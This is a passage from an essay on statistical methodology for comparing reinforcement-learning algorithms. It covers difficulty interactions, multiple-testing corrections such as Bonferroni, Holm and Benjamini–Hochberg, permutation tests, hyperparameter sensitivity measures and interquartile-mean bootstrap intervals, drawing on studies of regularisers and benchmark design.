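With TRPO, L2's gain is statistically significant only on the hard tasks, but it is not significantly larger there than on the easy ones. The gain is 0.34 on the hard tasks (p = 0.00) and 0.21 on the easy ones (p = 0.12), so the interaction, the difference between the two gains, is 0.13. With 75 hard-task and 50 easy-task scores per method and the typical standard deviation of 0.66, the interaction's standard error is 0.17 and its p-value is about 0.45. Part of the contrast between the two gains' p-values comes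 from the number of runs, because the same gain produces a t-statistic 22% larger with 75 runs than with 50.

Over all four base algorithms, L2's interaction is much larger:

$$I=0.72-0.00=0.72,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=0.86\sqrt{\frac{2}{300}+\frac{2}{200}}=0.11.$$

This is 6.5 standard errors. Entropy regularisation gains 0.24 over the baseline on the hard tasks and nothing on the easy ones, an interaction of about 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03). Its z-score falls from 0.24 on the easy tasks to 0.13 on the hard ones, but the baseline's falls further, from 0.24 to −0.11. Every regulariser's interaction includes this 0.35 fall in the baseline, so the results for several regularisers are not independent confirmations of the pattern.

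These standard errors also treat all the scores as independent, although they are clustered by task. The labels "easy" and "hard" apply to whole tasks, so a claim about easy and hard tasks in general is based on only five observations. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five tasks are easy, so an exact test that shuffles the labels cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if L2's gain on every hard task exceeds its gain on both easy ones. A t-test on the five gains would have 3 degrees of freedom and would reach the 5% level only if the gains within each group had a standard deviation below about 0.25.

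The nine default tasks are more informative. L2 gains 0.28 on the three easy tasks and 0.85 on the hard ones. There are 84 ways to label three of the nine tasks as easy, so the p-value from a permutation test could be as low as 0.012. To test a narrower claim about the five sampled tasks under new hyperparameter settings, an experimenter could compute the hard-minus-easy difference at each of the 20 settings and run a t-test on those 20 values.

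### Room to improve

Liu and colleagues suggest that regularisation helps less on easy tasks because the baseline is often already strong there. They also suggest that hard tasks demand more generalisation, since the agent sees a smaller part of a larger state space in training. Under the first explanation, a regulariser could be equally useful on all tasks but show its benefit only where the baseline leaves room for improvement. The scaled returns at the sampled settings give this some support.

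| Base algorithm | L2's gain, easy | L2's gain, hard | Hard minus easy | Baseline's scaled return, easy | Baseline's scaled return, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −0.41 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 86.8 | 60.8 |
| TRPO | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| PPO | 0.18 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 93.7 | 66.6 |
| SAC | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 92.8 | 86.8 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 90.3 | 75.6 |

The interaction is large for A2C and PPO, whose baselines do much worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and small for TRPO, whose baseline does equally well on both. But the argument is partly circular, because scaled returns are relative to the best method in the experiment. If regularisation works especially well on a task, the baseline's scaled return there is automatically low.

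Measuring room to improve requires a ceiling from outside the comparison. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, have one for their navigation tasks, where they divide each return by the return of the shortest possible path. They then express an agent's gain as a share of the remaining headroom,

$$\frac{A-B}{1-B},$$

where $A$ is the agent's average performance during training and $B$ that of an agent trained from scratch, both between 0 and 1.

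The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about difficulty. Suppose a regulariser raises performance from 0.8 to 0.9 on an easy task and from 0.4 to 0.6 on a hard one. The absolute gain is twice as large on the hard task, but the regulariser closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1 on the easy task and only a third on the hard one. An interaction between regulariser and difficulty that depends on the scale in this way is weak evidence about the regulariser itself.

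Dividing by headroom also gives unstable scores when little headroom is left. On the robot task Handle-press-side, the method proposed by Nath and colleagues averages 0.95 out of 1 and a rival averages 0.99, but their headroom scores are −4.67 and 0.43. Two easy tasks, on which the proposed method averages 0.95, account for most of its average headroom score of −1.21 over ten robot tasks, even though the division was meant to give easy tasks fair weight.

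A third explanation is that regularisation mainly repairs bad hyperparameter settings, which may happen to be more common on hard tasks. PPO's failure on Humanoid with its default settings is one such case. To check this, an experimenter could sort cells by the baseline's return instead of by task. The runs used for sorting would have to be separate from those used to measure the gain, because an unlucky baseline run both lowers the baseline's return and raises the apparent gain.

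### Opposite effects in one total

L2's gain of 0.00 on the easy tasks averages a large loss with A2C and smaller gains with the other three base algorithms. With A2C, L2 scores 0.08 and the baseline 0.49, a significant loss (p = 0.00). With the others, L2 is ahead by 0.21, 0.18 and 0.03. The loss and gains cancel, so both totals are 0.24 and the difference is not significant (p = 0.99). The loss also doesn't show in A2C's total over all five tasks, where L2 scores 0.52 and the baseline 0.17, because L2's gain on the hard tasks outweighs it.

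L2 probably does perform worse than the baseline, though the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.00 suggests. The scaled returns (69.9 for L2 and 86.8 for the baseline) agree with the z-scores. But the test on ranks gives p = 0.09, and at the default settings L2 was slightly ahead of the baseline on the easy tasks with A2C. L2's disadvantage may therefore depend on which hyperparameter settings were sampled.

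An experimenter can test whether the gains differ between base algorithms, rather than whether their average is zero. The usual method weights each gain by its precision and measures how far the gains lie from their weighted average. For L2 on the easy tasks, this gives p < 0.01 if the runs are independent. When the test is significant, the separate gains are more informative than the total.

Totals also depend on the mix of tasks. L2 gains 0.00 on easy tasks and 0.72 on hard ones, so its overall gain of 0.43 in this experiment is 0.72 times the share of hard tasks. A benchmark with two easy tasks for every hard one would give 0.24. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem for Atari games in *AdaStop*. They ask whether one agent is better than another if it wins on more than 20 of 26 games and loses only on some easy ones. They know of no statistical guarantee for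 that kind of conclusion, and restrict their own test to a single task.

### Eighty-seven p-values in one table

Splitting results by algorithm and difficulty also multiplies the number of tests. Liu and colleagues compare z-scores for six regularisers with the baseline at the sampled settings, using 15 columns: easy, hard and total for each of the four base algorithms and for all four together. The table has 87 p-values, as three entries for dropout with TRPO are missing. The paper has eleven such tables, with about 900 p-values in total.

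If no regulariser made any difference, about four of the 87 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. In fact 56 do, so chance cannot account for most of them, but it is hard to know which of the 56 reflect real differences.

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For $m$ independent tests at the 5% level with no real differences, it is $1-0.95^m$, which is 26% for six tests and 99% for 87. Colas and colleagues describe it as growing linearly with the number of tests, which is a good approximation only for a few tests. They recommend the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 87 tests, the significance level for each test is 0.05/87, or about 0.0006.

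Readers cannot apply this limit to 49 of the p-values in the published table, because they appear as 0.00 and could be anything below 0.005. Some of them can be reconstructed. L2's overall lead has a t-statistic of nearly 8 and passes easily. L2's loss with A2C on the easy tasks and its gain with TRPO on the hard tasks both fail, with p-values of about 0.002. Entropy's overall lead also fails, with p = 0.01. With three or four decimal places, readers could have checked every entry.

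### Three corrections on one row

Weight clipping, for example, has eight p-values excluding the totals, one for each combination of base algorithm and difficulty level. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with the limit each must meet under two further corrections.

| Comparison with the baseline | Gain | Published p | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, hard | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
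| PPO, hard | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| TRPO, easy | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| TRPO, hard | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| SAC, easy | −0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| SAC, hard | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| PPO, easy | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| A2C, easy | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/8 = 0.0063 for all eight, and only the first two pass.

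*Holm's correction* goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, starting with the same limit as Bonferroni. After each significant result, the next limit is 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain, and the procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit. Here it stops at the third test, because 0.01, taken as printed, is above 0.0083, so the same two results remain significant. A third p-value of 0.007 would have been significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni and offers the same protection, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

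The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The $i$th smallest of $m$ p-values has the limit $0.05\,i/m$. The experimenter finds the largest p-value that meets its own limit and declares it and all smaller ones significant. The fifth p-value, 0.02, is below its limit of 0.0313, so all five results remain significant. One of the five is that weight clipping harms SAC on the easy tasks, but a list of significant p-values does not show the direction of the effects.

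On the full table, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps 54 or 55 of the 56 results. The two-decimal rounding hardly matters because the many small p-values raise the limit to about 0.03. Bonferroni or Holm is suitable when even one false claim would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg when the aim is a broad search for effects to study further.

### Overlapping tests

The 87 tests reuse the same data. Each total combines runs that also appear in the easy and hard columns, and the last three columns combine the runs of all four base algorithms. Only 46 of the p-values come from separate combinations of algorithm and difficulty. Within a column, all six regularisers are compared with the same baseline runs, so if those runs score low by chance, every regulariser looks better. With equal variances and independent runs, two regularisers' differences from the same baseline have a correlation of 0.5.

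False positives therefore tend to occur together. The expected number is still about four, but an experimenter may see none in one experiment and a dozen in the next. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests depend on each other, though they become stricter than necessary. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the limits by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, which is 2.7 for eight tests and 5.0 for 87.

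Shuffling the data can account for the overlap directly. Mathieu and colleagues, who say that RL researchers have almost never corrected for multiple tests when comparing agents, use a *step-down* permutation test:

1. Compute the difference in mean score for every pair of agents.
2. Shuffle the agents' labels many times, and record the largest difference among all pairs each time.
3. If the largest real difference exceeds 95% of the recorded values, declare that pair different and remove it.
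4. Repeat with the remaining pairs until none exceeds the new threshold.

When tests overlap, their shuffled differences rise and fall together, so the largest difference is smaller than it would be for independent tests, which lowers the threshold. AdaStop also lets the experimenter add seeds in stages, such as five at a time up to 30, by dividing the permitted error among the stages. Five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah, but 30 runs each were not enough on Hopper. The strict guarantee for small samples covers only the hypothesis that two agents have identical score distributions. For the hypothesis that their means are equal, the guarantee is approximate and requires enough runs.

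Tests at different points on a learning curve can also depend on each other. Suppose an experimenter compares two algorithms at each of the last 100 evaluation points and declares a winner if at least 50 tests are significant. If the algorithms don't differ, the expected number of false positives is $100\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level of each test. The probability of 50 or more false positives is at most $100\alpha/50=2\alpha$, however strongly the points depend on each other. Colas and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ at 0.025 and require the experimenter to choose the criterion before running any test.

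### Seven seeds and 133 tests

Nath and colleagues' October 2026 paper illustrates these problems in current work. It concerns lifelong learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks and tries to reuse old skills without forgetting them. The proposed method, AMSC, measures how similar a new task is to earlier ones and mixes in the stored policies from the most similar tasks.

The team ran every method on the same seven seeds and compared them with an exact *sign-flip test*. For each seed, they subtract the rival's score from AMSC's. As in a sign test, all $2^7=128$ patterns of signs are equally likely if the methods are equally good. The p-value is the share of patterns with an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If AMSC wins on all seven seeds, only the real pattern and its mirror image qualify, and

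$$p=\frac{2}{128}\approx0.016.$$

No p-value can be lower than that. The paper reports 133 such p-values in four tables and states that it does not adjust them. Bonferroni's limit for four tests is 0.0125, so with four or more tests no result could pass, however large AMSC's lead. Holm's correction starts from the same limit, so no result could pass that either. This reflects the use of only seven seeds and does not cast doubt on AMSC's advantage. On the first benchmark, for example, AMSC averages 0.94 and its closest modular rival 0.81. Ten seeds would be enough for a result to pass Bonferroni's limit for the 14 rivals on one metric, and 13 seeds would be enough for all 133 tests.

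Results can still be significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, because many p-values share the minimum. Of the 14 comparisons of average performance on the first benchmark, 12 have p-values below 0.05, and 11 remain significant after correction. The correction removes more results from the 28 tests in which the team changed one component of AMSC at a time. Sixteen have p-values below 0.05, but only the nine at the minimum remain significant, and only narrowly (0.0156 against a limit of 0.0161). AMSC's advantage over a version that learns its mixing weights, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.047 on the navigation tasks, is no longer significant.

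### Naming one comparison in advance

The best protection against false positives from many tests is to choose one primary comparison before seeing the results. That comparison needs no correction, because it is a single test at the 5% level. The experimenter has to specify the two methods, the metric, the tasks, the unit of analysis and the decision rule in advance, much as Yu did in his pre-registered test of robustness.

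In the regularisation study, the default-setting experiment had already ranked L2 first. For the sampled settings, Liu and colleagues could have made L2 against the baseline the primary comparison, using average z-score over all five tasks and treating the 20 settings as the units, and then tested the interaction between L2 and difficulty. An experimenter who fixes such an order in advance can test each hypothesis at the full 5% level, as long as they stop at the first non-significant result. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because any false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the sequence.

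The other comparisons are still worth publishing, since readers would need a table split by algorithm and difficulty to see that L2 may hurt A2C on easy tasks. For these comparisons, estimates with confidence intervals are more useful than a grid of p-values, and the next experiment can test a surprising result as its primary comparison.

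## Other ways to compare methods over many settings

Liu and colleagues' procedure estimates the average difference between two methods over a few sampled settings. That average is useful to someone who will pick a setting from the same grid without testing it first. Someone who plans to tune for each task, or who needs one setting that works everywhere, needs a different measure, and which method is better can depend on the measure used.

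### Performance without tuning

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ask which algorithms work well on many tasks with little or no tuning for each. They object to the usual practice of tuning an algorithm and then reporting only the tuned runs. In their extreme hypothetical example, an algorithm's hyperparameters include every weight of the policy. Tuning alone could then find the best policy, and the published score would be excellent even if the algorithm learned nothing.

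Their remedy is to make the choice of hyperparameters part of the algorithm. They call an algorithm *complete* if it can start on a new task with only basic facts about it, such as the number of possible actions. The simplest way to complete an existing algorithm is to define a probability distribution over its hyperparameters and draw a new setting for every run. Each result then reflects random variation in both the setting and the seed, and 25 runs cover 25 settings instead of five, so the average estimates performance on new settings more precisely.

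Jordan's team draws settings separately for each algorithm. When two methods share a base algorithm, as L2 and the unregularised baseline do, an experimenter can instead draw a new setting for each pair of runs and use it for both methods, which keeps the advantage of pairing.

#### Performance percentiles

To compare tasks, Jordan and colleagues replace each return with its position among another algorithm's returns. Let $X_{i,j}$ be the return of a random run of algorithm $i$ on task $j$, and let $F_{k,j}(x)$ be the probability that algorithm $k$ returns $x$ or less on that task. The *performance percentile* of a return $x$ is a weighted average over the reference algorithms,

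$$\bar F_j(x)=\sum_k w_{j,k}\,F_{k,j}(x),$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose four runs of a single reference algorithm return 100, 200, 1900 and 2000. A return's score is the fraction of these runs that are lower, so 300 and 1800 both score 0.5, while 1950 scores 0.75. The score measures how rarely the reference algorithm reaches a given return. Going from 300 to 1800 doesn't raise the score, despite the gain of 1500 points, because no reference run falls between them.

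The average of $F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})$ over the runs of algorithm $i$ is the probability that a random run of $i$ does at least as well as a random run of $k$.

The weights still need choosing, and equal weights would favour an algorithm that suits a task with many near-copies in the benchmark. Jordan and colleagues take the weights from a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm, and the opponent picks a task and a reference algorithm. The first player's payoff is the probability just described, and the opponent tries to make it small. If $q^*_{j,k}$ is the opponent's strategy at equilibrium, the final score of algorithm $i$ is

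$$y_i=\sum_j\sum_k q^*_{j,k}\,\mathbb E\left[F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})\right].$$

Extra copies of a task don't change the score, because the opponent gains nothing from them. In an exact equilibrium, no algorithm can score above 0.5 (ignoring ties), because the opponent can always use the first player's own mix of algorithms as the reference. But the weights depend on which algorithms are included, so adding a third algorithm can change the order of two others, as it can with average ranks.

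#### What 10,000 runs can separate

Jordan and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs for each combination, or 1.65 million runs in all. Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rates, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored 0.46 and 0.44, significantly higher than the rest. Even with so many runs, the intervals were not enough to rank the other nine. PPO had the lowest score, 0.05. They say that all the algorithms are close to optimal when properly tuned, and that the scores differ mainly because some algorithms fail at more of the sampled settings.

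The team also repeated a smaller version of the evaluation, with four algorithms, 1000 times at each of several sample sizes. An interval method fails in a repetition if any of its 95% intervals misses the true score.

| Runs per algorithm and task | Bootstrap, failures | Bootstrap, pairs separated | t-based intervals, failures | t-based intervals, pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
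| 30 | 9.2% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 74% | 0% | 2% |
| 1000 | 5.7% | 83% | 0% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 83% | 0.3% | 83% |

Four algorithms make six pairs, so 83% is five pairs, and the sixth is nearly tied. A third method, which assumes nothing about the shape of the return distribution, never failed but separated only a third of the pairs with 10,000 runs. Jordan and colleagues recommend the t-based intervals with 1000 to 10,000 runs. That many runs is practical for small tasks and fast code, but not for Humanoid, where a single run takes at least 20 million steps. Much of this number comes from ranking many algorithms on many tasks at once, and an experimenter with one planned comparison needs far fewer runs.

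A complete algorithm's score also depends on the hyperparameter distribution its author chose. Suppose an algorithm works at any learning rate within one tenfold range and fails everywhere else. If an experimenter samples learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from a hundredfold range that includes the good one, half of the runs succeed. If the sampled range spans five powers of ten, a fifth succeed. PPO's last place therefore applies to PPO with the ranges that Jordan's team gave it. The team responds that knowing a good range is part of knowing how to use an algorithm, and that finding a better range should count as a research contribution. That is reasonable, provided that someone chose the ranges for every algorithm in the comparison with equal care.

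### One setting for every task

The cross-environment benchmark of Patterson and colleagues, which also produced the evidence on wrong orderings from few seeds, evaluates each algorithm at the single setting that works best over a whole group of tasks. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, such as three.
2. Replace each return with the share of all runs on that task, from every algorithm and setting, that scored lower.
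3. Average these scores over tasks and choose the best setting for each algorithm.
4. Run the chosen setting many more times on every task, and report the new runs.

Three runs can be enough for the first step because the third step averages them over all the tasks. The last step removes the bias from reporting the selected runs.

In 10,000 simulated experiments with three tuning runs and 250 evaluation runs, the benchmark always ranked four algorithms in the correct overall order. It took 1762 hours of computing, compared with 2208 hours for conventional tuning with ten runs per setting, which often gave a wrong order on single tasks. This comparison favors the benchmark because its correct rankings were based on an average over six tasks, while conventional tuning was judged on each task separately. The benchmark's orderings also varied on single tasks.

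Patterson and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two kinds of random noise that DDPG can add to the agent's actions for exploration. DDPG originally used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive values are correlated and push the agent in one direction for a while. Later researchers switched to independent Gaussian noise and remarked that it made no difference, but published no evidence. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings with three runs on each of 28 tasks, then ran the chosen settings 30 times per task. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was better on only ten of the 28 tasks, and much better on one.

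A sign test on those 28 tasks gives p = 0.18, which by itself does not show that the two kinds of noise are equally good. Patterson and colleagues rely instead on the confidence intervals for average performance, which show no meaningful difference even at their extremes. This is the right kind of evidence for claiming that two methods are equally good, especially if the experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter. The result applies to DDPG with one setting for all tasks, so correlated noise could still help someone who tunes for each task.

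The scores in step 2 depend on which settings are in the pool. If two methods are at the 60th and 80th percentiles, doubling the pool with settings that always fail moves them to the 80th and 90th, which halves the gap between them. A setting shared across tasks can also perform badly on some of them. Under the benchmark, DeepQ did worse than random actions on CliffWorld and LunarLander, although it had seemed reliable when tuned for each task. This matters to someone who needs one setting for many tasks, but it is no reason to avoid DeepQ on a single task that allows tuning.

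The benchmark chooses and evaluates its setting on the same tasks, so it does not measure how well that setting would transfer to new ones. Omi and colleagues tested transfer in their study of 162,864 trained policies. For each of six algorithms, they took the best 10% of settings on a group of tasks, computed the median of every numerical hyperparameter, and used these medians as new defaults on 25 other tasks. The average of the middle half of scores rose from 0.47 with library defaults to 0.70, halfway to the 0.93 that full tuning achieved. The medians seem to transfer because good values cover broad regions that overlap between tasks.

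### How much a method depends on tuning

The difference between the tuned score and the shared-setting score is a measure of its own. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, put each task's returns on a common scale that sets the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is an algorithm's average score on task $e$ with setting $h$, its *hyperparameter sensitivity* over a set of tasks $\mathcal E$ is

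$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

In an invented example with two tasks and three settings, the scores might be:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Medium learning rate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| High learning rate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95, and the best shared setting gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

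Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants that normalise its inputs or training signals, which developers often do because they believe it makes tuning easier. The team varied four hyperparameters over five values each, giving 625 settings, and ran each algorithm 200 times per setting on each of five simulated movement tasks. The study took more than 4.3 million runs in total.

No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Three variants normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. All three raised the tuned score but also made PPO more sensitive. Normalising the observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

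Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the shared-setting score, so if the tuned score rises by more than sensitivity does, the shared-setting score rises too. This happened with the most common variant, which standardises the advantages within each small batch of data. The other two variants, which divide the advantages by a running measure of the spread of returns, raised sensitivity more than they raised the tuned score. They therefore help someone who tunes for each task but harm someone who wants one setting for all five.

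The measure uses only the best settings, so an algorithm that works perfectly at one setting on every task and fails at the other 624 has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues also dropped settings at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs, and at the other settings averaged only the runs that didn't diverge, so divergence barely affects the result. With few seeds, even an insensitive algorithm would appear somewhat sensitive, because luck inflates the maximum on a single task more than the maximum of an average over five tasks. With 200 runs per setting, this bias should be small.

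They point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting does well. But when they left out each of the five tasks in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

#### The share of settings that work

A more direct way to find out whether tuning is easy is to count the settings that come close to the best. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, did this for offline algorithms that learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset. For each algorithm and task, they sampled 64 combinations of the learning rate and a second hyperparameter, the temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours the most promising actions in the data. Each combination had five seeds. If $\bar S(\lambda)$ is the typical success rate at setting $\lambda$ in the sample $C$, the share of near-best settings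 is

$$\rho_{0.9}=\frac{1}{|C|}\,\#\left\{\lambda\in C:\ \bar S(\lambda)\ge 0.9\max_{\lambda'\in C}\bar S(\lambda')\right\}.$$

The table shows results for two of the four tasks. In AntMaze-M, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in Scene, a robot arm handles several objects.

| Task | Algorithm | Best success rate | Settings within 90% of the best | Settings within 80% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
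| AntMaze-M | QRL | 0.84 | 59% | 70% |
| AntMaze-M | CRL | 0.83 | 66% | 80% |
| AntMaze-M | GCIVL | 0.74 | 3% | 28% |
| AntMaze-M | GCIQL | 0.70 | 3% | 5% |
| Scene | GCIQL | 0.87 | 47% | 66% |
| Scene | GCIVL | 0.73 | 41% | 64% |
| Scene | QRL | 0.22 | 8% | 19% |
| Scene | CRL | 0.19 | 3% | 25% |

The best success rates of GCIVL and CRL on AntMaze-M differ by only nine points, but a randomly chosen setting is over 20 times as likely to come near the method's best with CRL as with GCIVL. The share of settings that come near the best has to appear next to the success rate, because it doesn't show how good the best result is. On Scene, a quarter of CRL's settings reach at least 80% of its best success rate, which is only 0.19. The share also depends on the cut-off. GCIVL's share on AntMaze-M rises from 3% to 28% when the cut-off drops from 90% to 80% of its best result.

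Töpperwien and colleagues limit their conclusions to four tasks, two hyperparameters and the ranges they sampled. The ranges matter because sampling a wider range of learning rates would lower every share without changing any algorithm. The shares also depend on how they trained the agents. They split training into four phases, and every setting started each later phase from the same checkpoint, which came from the best setting of the previous phase. The figures in the table are from the last phase, so they show how many settings can finish training well from a good start. A setting that would have failed in the first phase can still count as a success.

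### One choice inside a large random search

An experimenter may care more about one ingredient, such as a regulariser, than about the whole algorithm, and intend to tune everything else. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) designed a procedure for this case in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, the first version of the 250,000-agent study.

When the researchers sampled all of the study's more than 50 design choices at once, hardly any agents learned. If each of 50 choices has a 10% chance of preventing learning, only about 0.5% of random combinations avoid every failure. The researchers therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as loss functions and network architecture, and sampled one group at a time while keeping the rest close to a standard PPO configuration. They varied the learning rate with every group because its best value may depend on many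 of the other choices.

To judge an option, such as one loss function, the team reports the 95th percentile score among the sampled configurations that use it. This approximates the best score someone could expect from trying about 20 such configurations at random, since the best of 20 exceeds the 95th percentile 64% of the time. The team also looks at the best 5% of all configurations. An option that appears much more often there than in the whole sample probably matters for good performance.

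Comparing options by their 95th percentile score can favour a different option from comparing them by their average, as Liu and colleagues do. An option that fails at most learning rates but is excellent at a few will have a poor average and a high 95th percentile. Omi and colleagues compromise by averaging the top quarter of settings for each algorithm and dataset. Their overall scores hardly changed when they trained new agents at a setting near the 95th percentile of the search. A setting at that level originally scored above the top-quarter average, so the scores probably agree because a setting selected for a lucky run usually scores lower when it is trained again.

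The search showed that details papers rarely mention can matter a great deal. Starting with much smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmful on Walker2d, so averaging over tasks would have hidden large effects in both directions.

The comparison of loss functions kept all other choices near PPO's usual values, which favors PPO, and PPO won on four of the five tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues say they do not intend a general ranking, since some of the other losses were meant for different conditions. Each configuration's score is also the median of three seeds, which hides occasional failures. If one run in five fails, the median is a failure only about one time in ten.

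#### Random search and regularisers

*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) applies random search to two regularisers for teams of agents, sampling 50 configurations per method. TeamReg trains agents to predict their teammates' actions and to be predictable themselves. CoachReg trains them to switch between sub-behaviours simultaneously, using a central "coach" that is present only during training. CoachReg consistently improved overall performance, while TeamReg helped on several cooperative tasks but could hurt performance when there was an opponent.

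Each method gets 50 configurations, but TeamReg adds two strengths to tune and CoachReg adds three, so the same number of draws covers their larger search spaces more thinly. This slightly favours the baseline. Fifty draws are also few for estimating how well the best configurations perform. There is an 8% chance that none of the 50 falls in the true top 5%, and a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the 95th percentile needs at least 72 draws.

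Later evidence supports Liu and colleagues' view that the benefit of a regulariser depends on the task. CQL, an offline algorithm that regularises its value estimates to keep them conservative, came last of the ten algorithms in Omi and colleagues' continuous-control comparison, but third of five on Atari. For ReBRAC, another offline algorithm, the strength of the policy regulariser affected continuous-control scores more than any other hyperparameter did. But these results concern other kinds of regularisation, so they do not test whether L2 beats an unregularised policy or entropy regularisation.

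An experimenter could test this directly in a random search by leaving L2 out of half the configurations and comparing the two halves on average and at the 95th percentile. If every configuration runs on every task, the same runs would also show whether L2 makes an algorithm less sensitive to its other settings.

### Uncertainty over a fixed set of tasks

Any of these scores needs an interval, and most studies have only a few runs per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend two tools for studies with three to ten runs per task. The *interquartile mean* pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The *stratified bootstrap* estimates an interval for this mean by resampling runs with replacement within each task, keeping the original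 number of runs per task, and recomputing the mean for each of thousands of resamples.

The team tested these tools with 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. Researchers had usually compared the median score over games, based on three to 20 runs. That median is so noisy that a reliable comparison needs 50 to 100 runs. It is also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. The interquartile mean had much narrower intervals. For one algorithm, the bootstrap intervals for this mean were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

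A few runs per task can be enough because the scores are pooled across tasks. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, and the noise in individual games largely averages out. Pooling helps much less in a study with five tasks and five runs per task, which has only 25 scores.

The interquartile mean can also exclude a whole task when there are few tasks. With 25 scores, it discards the lowest six and the highest six. Suppose a baseline scores 0.8 in every run on four tasks and 0 in all five runs on Humanoid. Its mean is 0.64, but its interquartile mean is 0.8. A regulariser that fixed Humanoid completely would raise the mean to 0.8 and leave the interquartile mean unchanged. Liu and colleagues found some of their largest gains on Humanoid, so the interquartile mean could have hidden a main benefit of regularisation. The risk is smaller with 26 games, but a method can still fail on six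 of them without lowering its interquartile mean.

The stratified bootstrap interval does not account for which tasks the experimenter chose, because every resample contains the same tasks. In the invented example with five settings, five tasks and five seeds, the standard error was 0.08 for the tested settings and tasks and 0.27 for new ones. Resampling seeds within each cell estimates the 0.08. If the experimenter draws a new setting for every run, as Jordan and colleagues do, resampling runs within each task also accounts for variation between settings, but still not for variation between tasks.

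Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because readers tend to treat a non-significant difference as no difference and a significant one as important. They prefer intervals for the size of an improvement, and also suggest reporting the average probability that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on the same task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found that this probability was only 50 to 70% for several published improvements.

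### Whether to combine tasks at all

In October 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro, who also co-wrote Agarwal's paper, argued for less emphasis on aggregate scores. His paper, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends analysing each game separately. It compares DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. Their order changes dramatically depending on which subset of Atari games is used. Castro adds that the effect of hyperparameters varies from game to game, which makes any overall ranking doubtful. He would prefer researchers to ask which games a method helps with, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gains persist when the settings change.

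This is a strong argument against using a total as the only result. Omi and colleagues provide more evidence from offline learning. They drew 8000 random benchmarks of 10 to 20 datasets from their continuous-control collection and searched for ones that favoured particular algorithms. For each of three algorithms, they found a benchmark of only 10 or 12 datasets on which it came first by a clear margin. Rankings also transferred poorly between datasets from different sources, such as human operators, scripted controllers and trained agents. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between sources was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

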